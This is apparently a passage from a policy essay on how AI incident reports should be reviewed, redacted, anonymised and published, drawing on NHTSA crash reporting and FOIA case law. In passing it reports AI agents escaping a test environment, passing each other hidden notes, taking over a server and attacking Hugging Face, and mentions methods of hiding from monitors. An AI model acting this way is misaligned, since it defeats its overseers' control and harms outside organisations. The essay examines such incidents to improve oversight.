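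An AI regulator could do the review itself and be allowed to remove only unfixed weaknesses, working credentials, personal data and instructions for disabling safeguards. The developer could point out a danger but not delete anything, and the researcher could publish if nobody had objected within 30 days. OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood investigators gave the company much more power than that.

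Even with a fair review, other scientists may not be able to check the work. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that an Article 40 contract would stop researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including a journal's peer reviewers. The regulator could let a second vetted team repeat the most important analyses with the same data.

### Four ways to publish a report

Most people will never apply for access to anything, so what they can learn depends on what the regulator or the developer publishes.

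| Form of release | What a reader can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Whether the explanation fits the evidence, and whether the safeguards worked | Attackers can read it too, and the developer may write less |
| Redacted report | Most of the explanation, and where something is missing | A gap may hide a danger or just an embarrassment |
| Delayed report | The same as the full report, but later | Nobody outside can use it in the meantime |
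| Aggregate summary | Whether totals rise or fall | Nobody can check a single case |

Only a full report lets an outsider test the developer's account promptly and completely. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest, though, that someone might attack a company just to make it reveal confidential information in the resulting report. Such attacks are probably rare, but the risk is a good reason not to publish raw logs automatically.

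Delaying a report works well when the danger is temporary, as with a flaw that the developer will repair next month. It helps a company much less if it fears lawsuits or bad press, because those can follow whenever the report appears. Delay can also make an anonymous report easier to trace to the developer, which by then may have released the model and published the dates of its tests.

A summary like the yearly one California plans is the safest for companies. It is also the least useful for readers, because a total can rise for several reasons.

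A regulator could also publish these forms in sequence, with a two-sentence notice immediately, a redacted report after a month, and the missing passages once the developer had fixed the weakness. Readers would know from the start that an incident had happened, which would make it harder for anyone to forget the later versions.

### Five companies are too few to hide among

A regulator may leave out a developer's name to protect the developer's reputation. Suppose there are five large developers, and the regulator writes that an unreleased model got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test in July. The month, the kind of test, and the fact that the model was unreleased are all clues to which developer it was.

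If each of the other four developers has an even chance of fitting each clue, independently of the other clues, then each has a one-in-eight chance of fitting all three. The chance that none of the four fits all three is (7/8)⁴, about 59%, so the anonymous sentence probably describes only one company.

| Clues in the summary | Chance that only one developer fits |
|---|---|
| Three | 59% |
| Two | 32% |
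| One | 6% |
| None | 0% |

If the summary leaves out the details, readers learn only that a model got out of a test environment. Leaving them out protects the company, but other developers can't tell which of their tests to check, or whether the safeguards on released models would have prevented the escape.

Pilots' reports to NASA are harder to trace to the people who wrote them because there are so many. If NASA receives 10,000 in a month and one in eight fits the same three clues, about 1,250 people could have written any report that fits.

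The calculation probably overstates how hard it is to identify AI companies, because it leaves out their announcements and employees who talk. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may recognize a developer from the tests it ran. Similarly, Lukyanov and Salakhov say that publishing only a count can't restore anonymity on their expert panels if outsiders already know who has which conflict.

Leaving out the name also hurts the other four companies, because a reader who can't identify the developer may suspect all five. A company with a good record might reasonably prefer that reports name the developer.

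Statistical methods don't help much with so few companies. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narratives with broad categories that each contain enough reports. If developers file six reports a year, the only category broad enough may be one that covers every incident. Another standard method adds a small random error to each published number. An error of two hardly affects a total of 10,000 but makes a total of three useless.

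Companies can also subtract their own reports from the published total. If the regulator announces three incidents and a developer filed two, the developer knows that its rivals filed one. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could submit reports designed to extract a competitor's information from the published totals.

The regulator can often avoid the problem by describing the weakness rather than the event. On May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents. A regulator that knew about it could have told every developer to check whether its test agents were leaving each other notes, without naming the date, model or company. Other developers would have received most of the technical lesson two months before the public heard about the Hugging Face breach. But nobody could have used that bulletin to judge whether OpenAI had responded properly.

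### Who decides what to black out

In US reports on automated-vehicle crashes, companies make the first decision about redactions. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. NHTSA publishes the reports in a file anyone can download, but a company can claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative.

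Without the narrative, a reader can still see the date, the company and how badly anyone was hurt, but often can't tell whether the automated car caused the crash or was hit by another driver while stopped. Waymo has generally left its narratives public. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its narratives, including those about its new robotaxi service in Austin in 2025.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld information about Tesla crashes. Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the information to assess its technology. That argument is plausible for the software version, since a rival could track whether each update reduced crashes, but much less convincing for a field where the answer is mostly yes or no. Waymo's practice of publishing crash narratives also suggests that a company can do so and stay competitive, though Tesla sells cars to private owners and may have more personal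 details to remove.

In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. The agency wanted to spare companies unnecessary paperwork, and towing is a poor measure of how dangerous a crash was. But anyone who compares totals from before and after the change may attribute a drop to safer cars when the narrower rule caused it. An AI regulator that changes its definition of an incident should publish counts under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

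Someone who wants a hidden field can request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the Supreme Court made such requests harder to win in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. Under the test most courts then applied to information that companies had to provide, the government could generally withhold the information only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The trial court found no such harm and ordered the release.

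The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. It held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when the owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would have required the government to show that release would cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

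The earlier *Critical Mass* ruling made it easy to withhold reports that nuclear plants volunteered, but kept the stricter test for compulsory ones. After *Argus Leader*, a compulsory AI incident report can also qualify as confidential if the developer normally keeps such material private and a federal agency promises to protect it. Developers would easily meet the first condition because they almost never publish their internal logs.

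The ruling covers only commercial information, and a 2016 amendment to the Act also requires agencies to foresee some harm from releasing information before withholding it. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that this means harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the old test. The agency also decides whether to promise privacy. If it announces in advance that it will publish certain fields, a developer will have a much weaker claim that it submitted them in confidence.

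The best rule for AI reports would probably combine that announcement with a limited right to object. The regulator would list the fields it normally publishes. A developer could ask to hide a specific passage, giving a reason and proposing an end date, but the regulator would decide. The published version would mark where text was removed and state the reason. A regulator with too few staff may approve every request, so it should also publish how many it refuses.

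### Three positions on what the public should get

Gabriel Accascina proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" in CircleID. His best argument is that a company will describe its mistakes more openly if the description stays private, while other developers mainly need to know what to fix.

The weakest point is that the public has to trust whoever writes the lessons. Accascina wants international public bodies to help distribute them but doesn't think these bodies need access to the confidential reports, so they couldn't tell if an embarrassing lesson had been left out. Letting vetted researchers compare a random sample of lessons with the original reports would help. A careless company would still face little public pressure, because readers wouldn't know which company it was.

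The Institute of Medicine's compromise for hospitals was to publish cases of serious harm and keep reports of near misses confidential. This limits secrecy to the incidents most likely to go unreported without it. People who were hurt also have a stronger claim to an explanation than people who were only put at risk.

But if only serious incidents are made public, the most informative ones may stay secret. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and a strict definition of serious harm could have kept it confidential. Lawmakers could cover that case by counting any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems as serious. Companies could still understate how serious an incident was, and the public couldn't check without seeing the report.

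Others would publish everything by default and allow only short delays for specific dangers. They can argue that nobody knows in advance who will need a report, as the discoveries that followed Hugging Face's post showed. Arnold and Llerena, who also want to protect confidential business information, note that many of the best questions about the breach came from employees of other developers, academics and online skeptics. A regulator choosing readers privately would probably have missed some of them.

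Publication by default is weakest for incidents that only the developer knows about. The company can avoid the publicity by writing less or not searching its old test runs, and no AI regulator yet has a record of using fines or random log audits to prevent this. A few dangers also have no obvious end date. A method of hiding from one company's monitors might work on another's for years, so the passage describing it would have to be withheld for a long time.

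These positions would have led to different outcomes after July 5, when OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken over a server. Accascina's rule would have required a bulletin describing the weakness without naming the company. The Institute of Medicine's rule would have kept the report confidential, because no outsider had been harmed. Publication by default would have made the report public once OpenAI had secured the server, which it replaced before restarting its tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, so even the fastest of these rules would have given outsiders only about four days to read the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.
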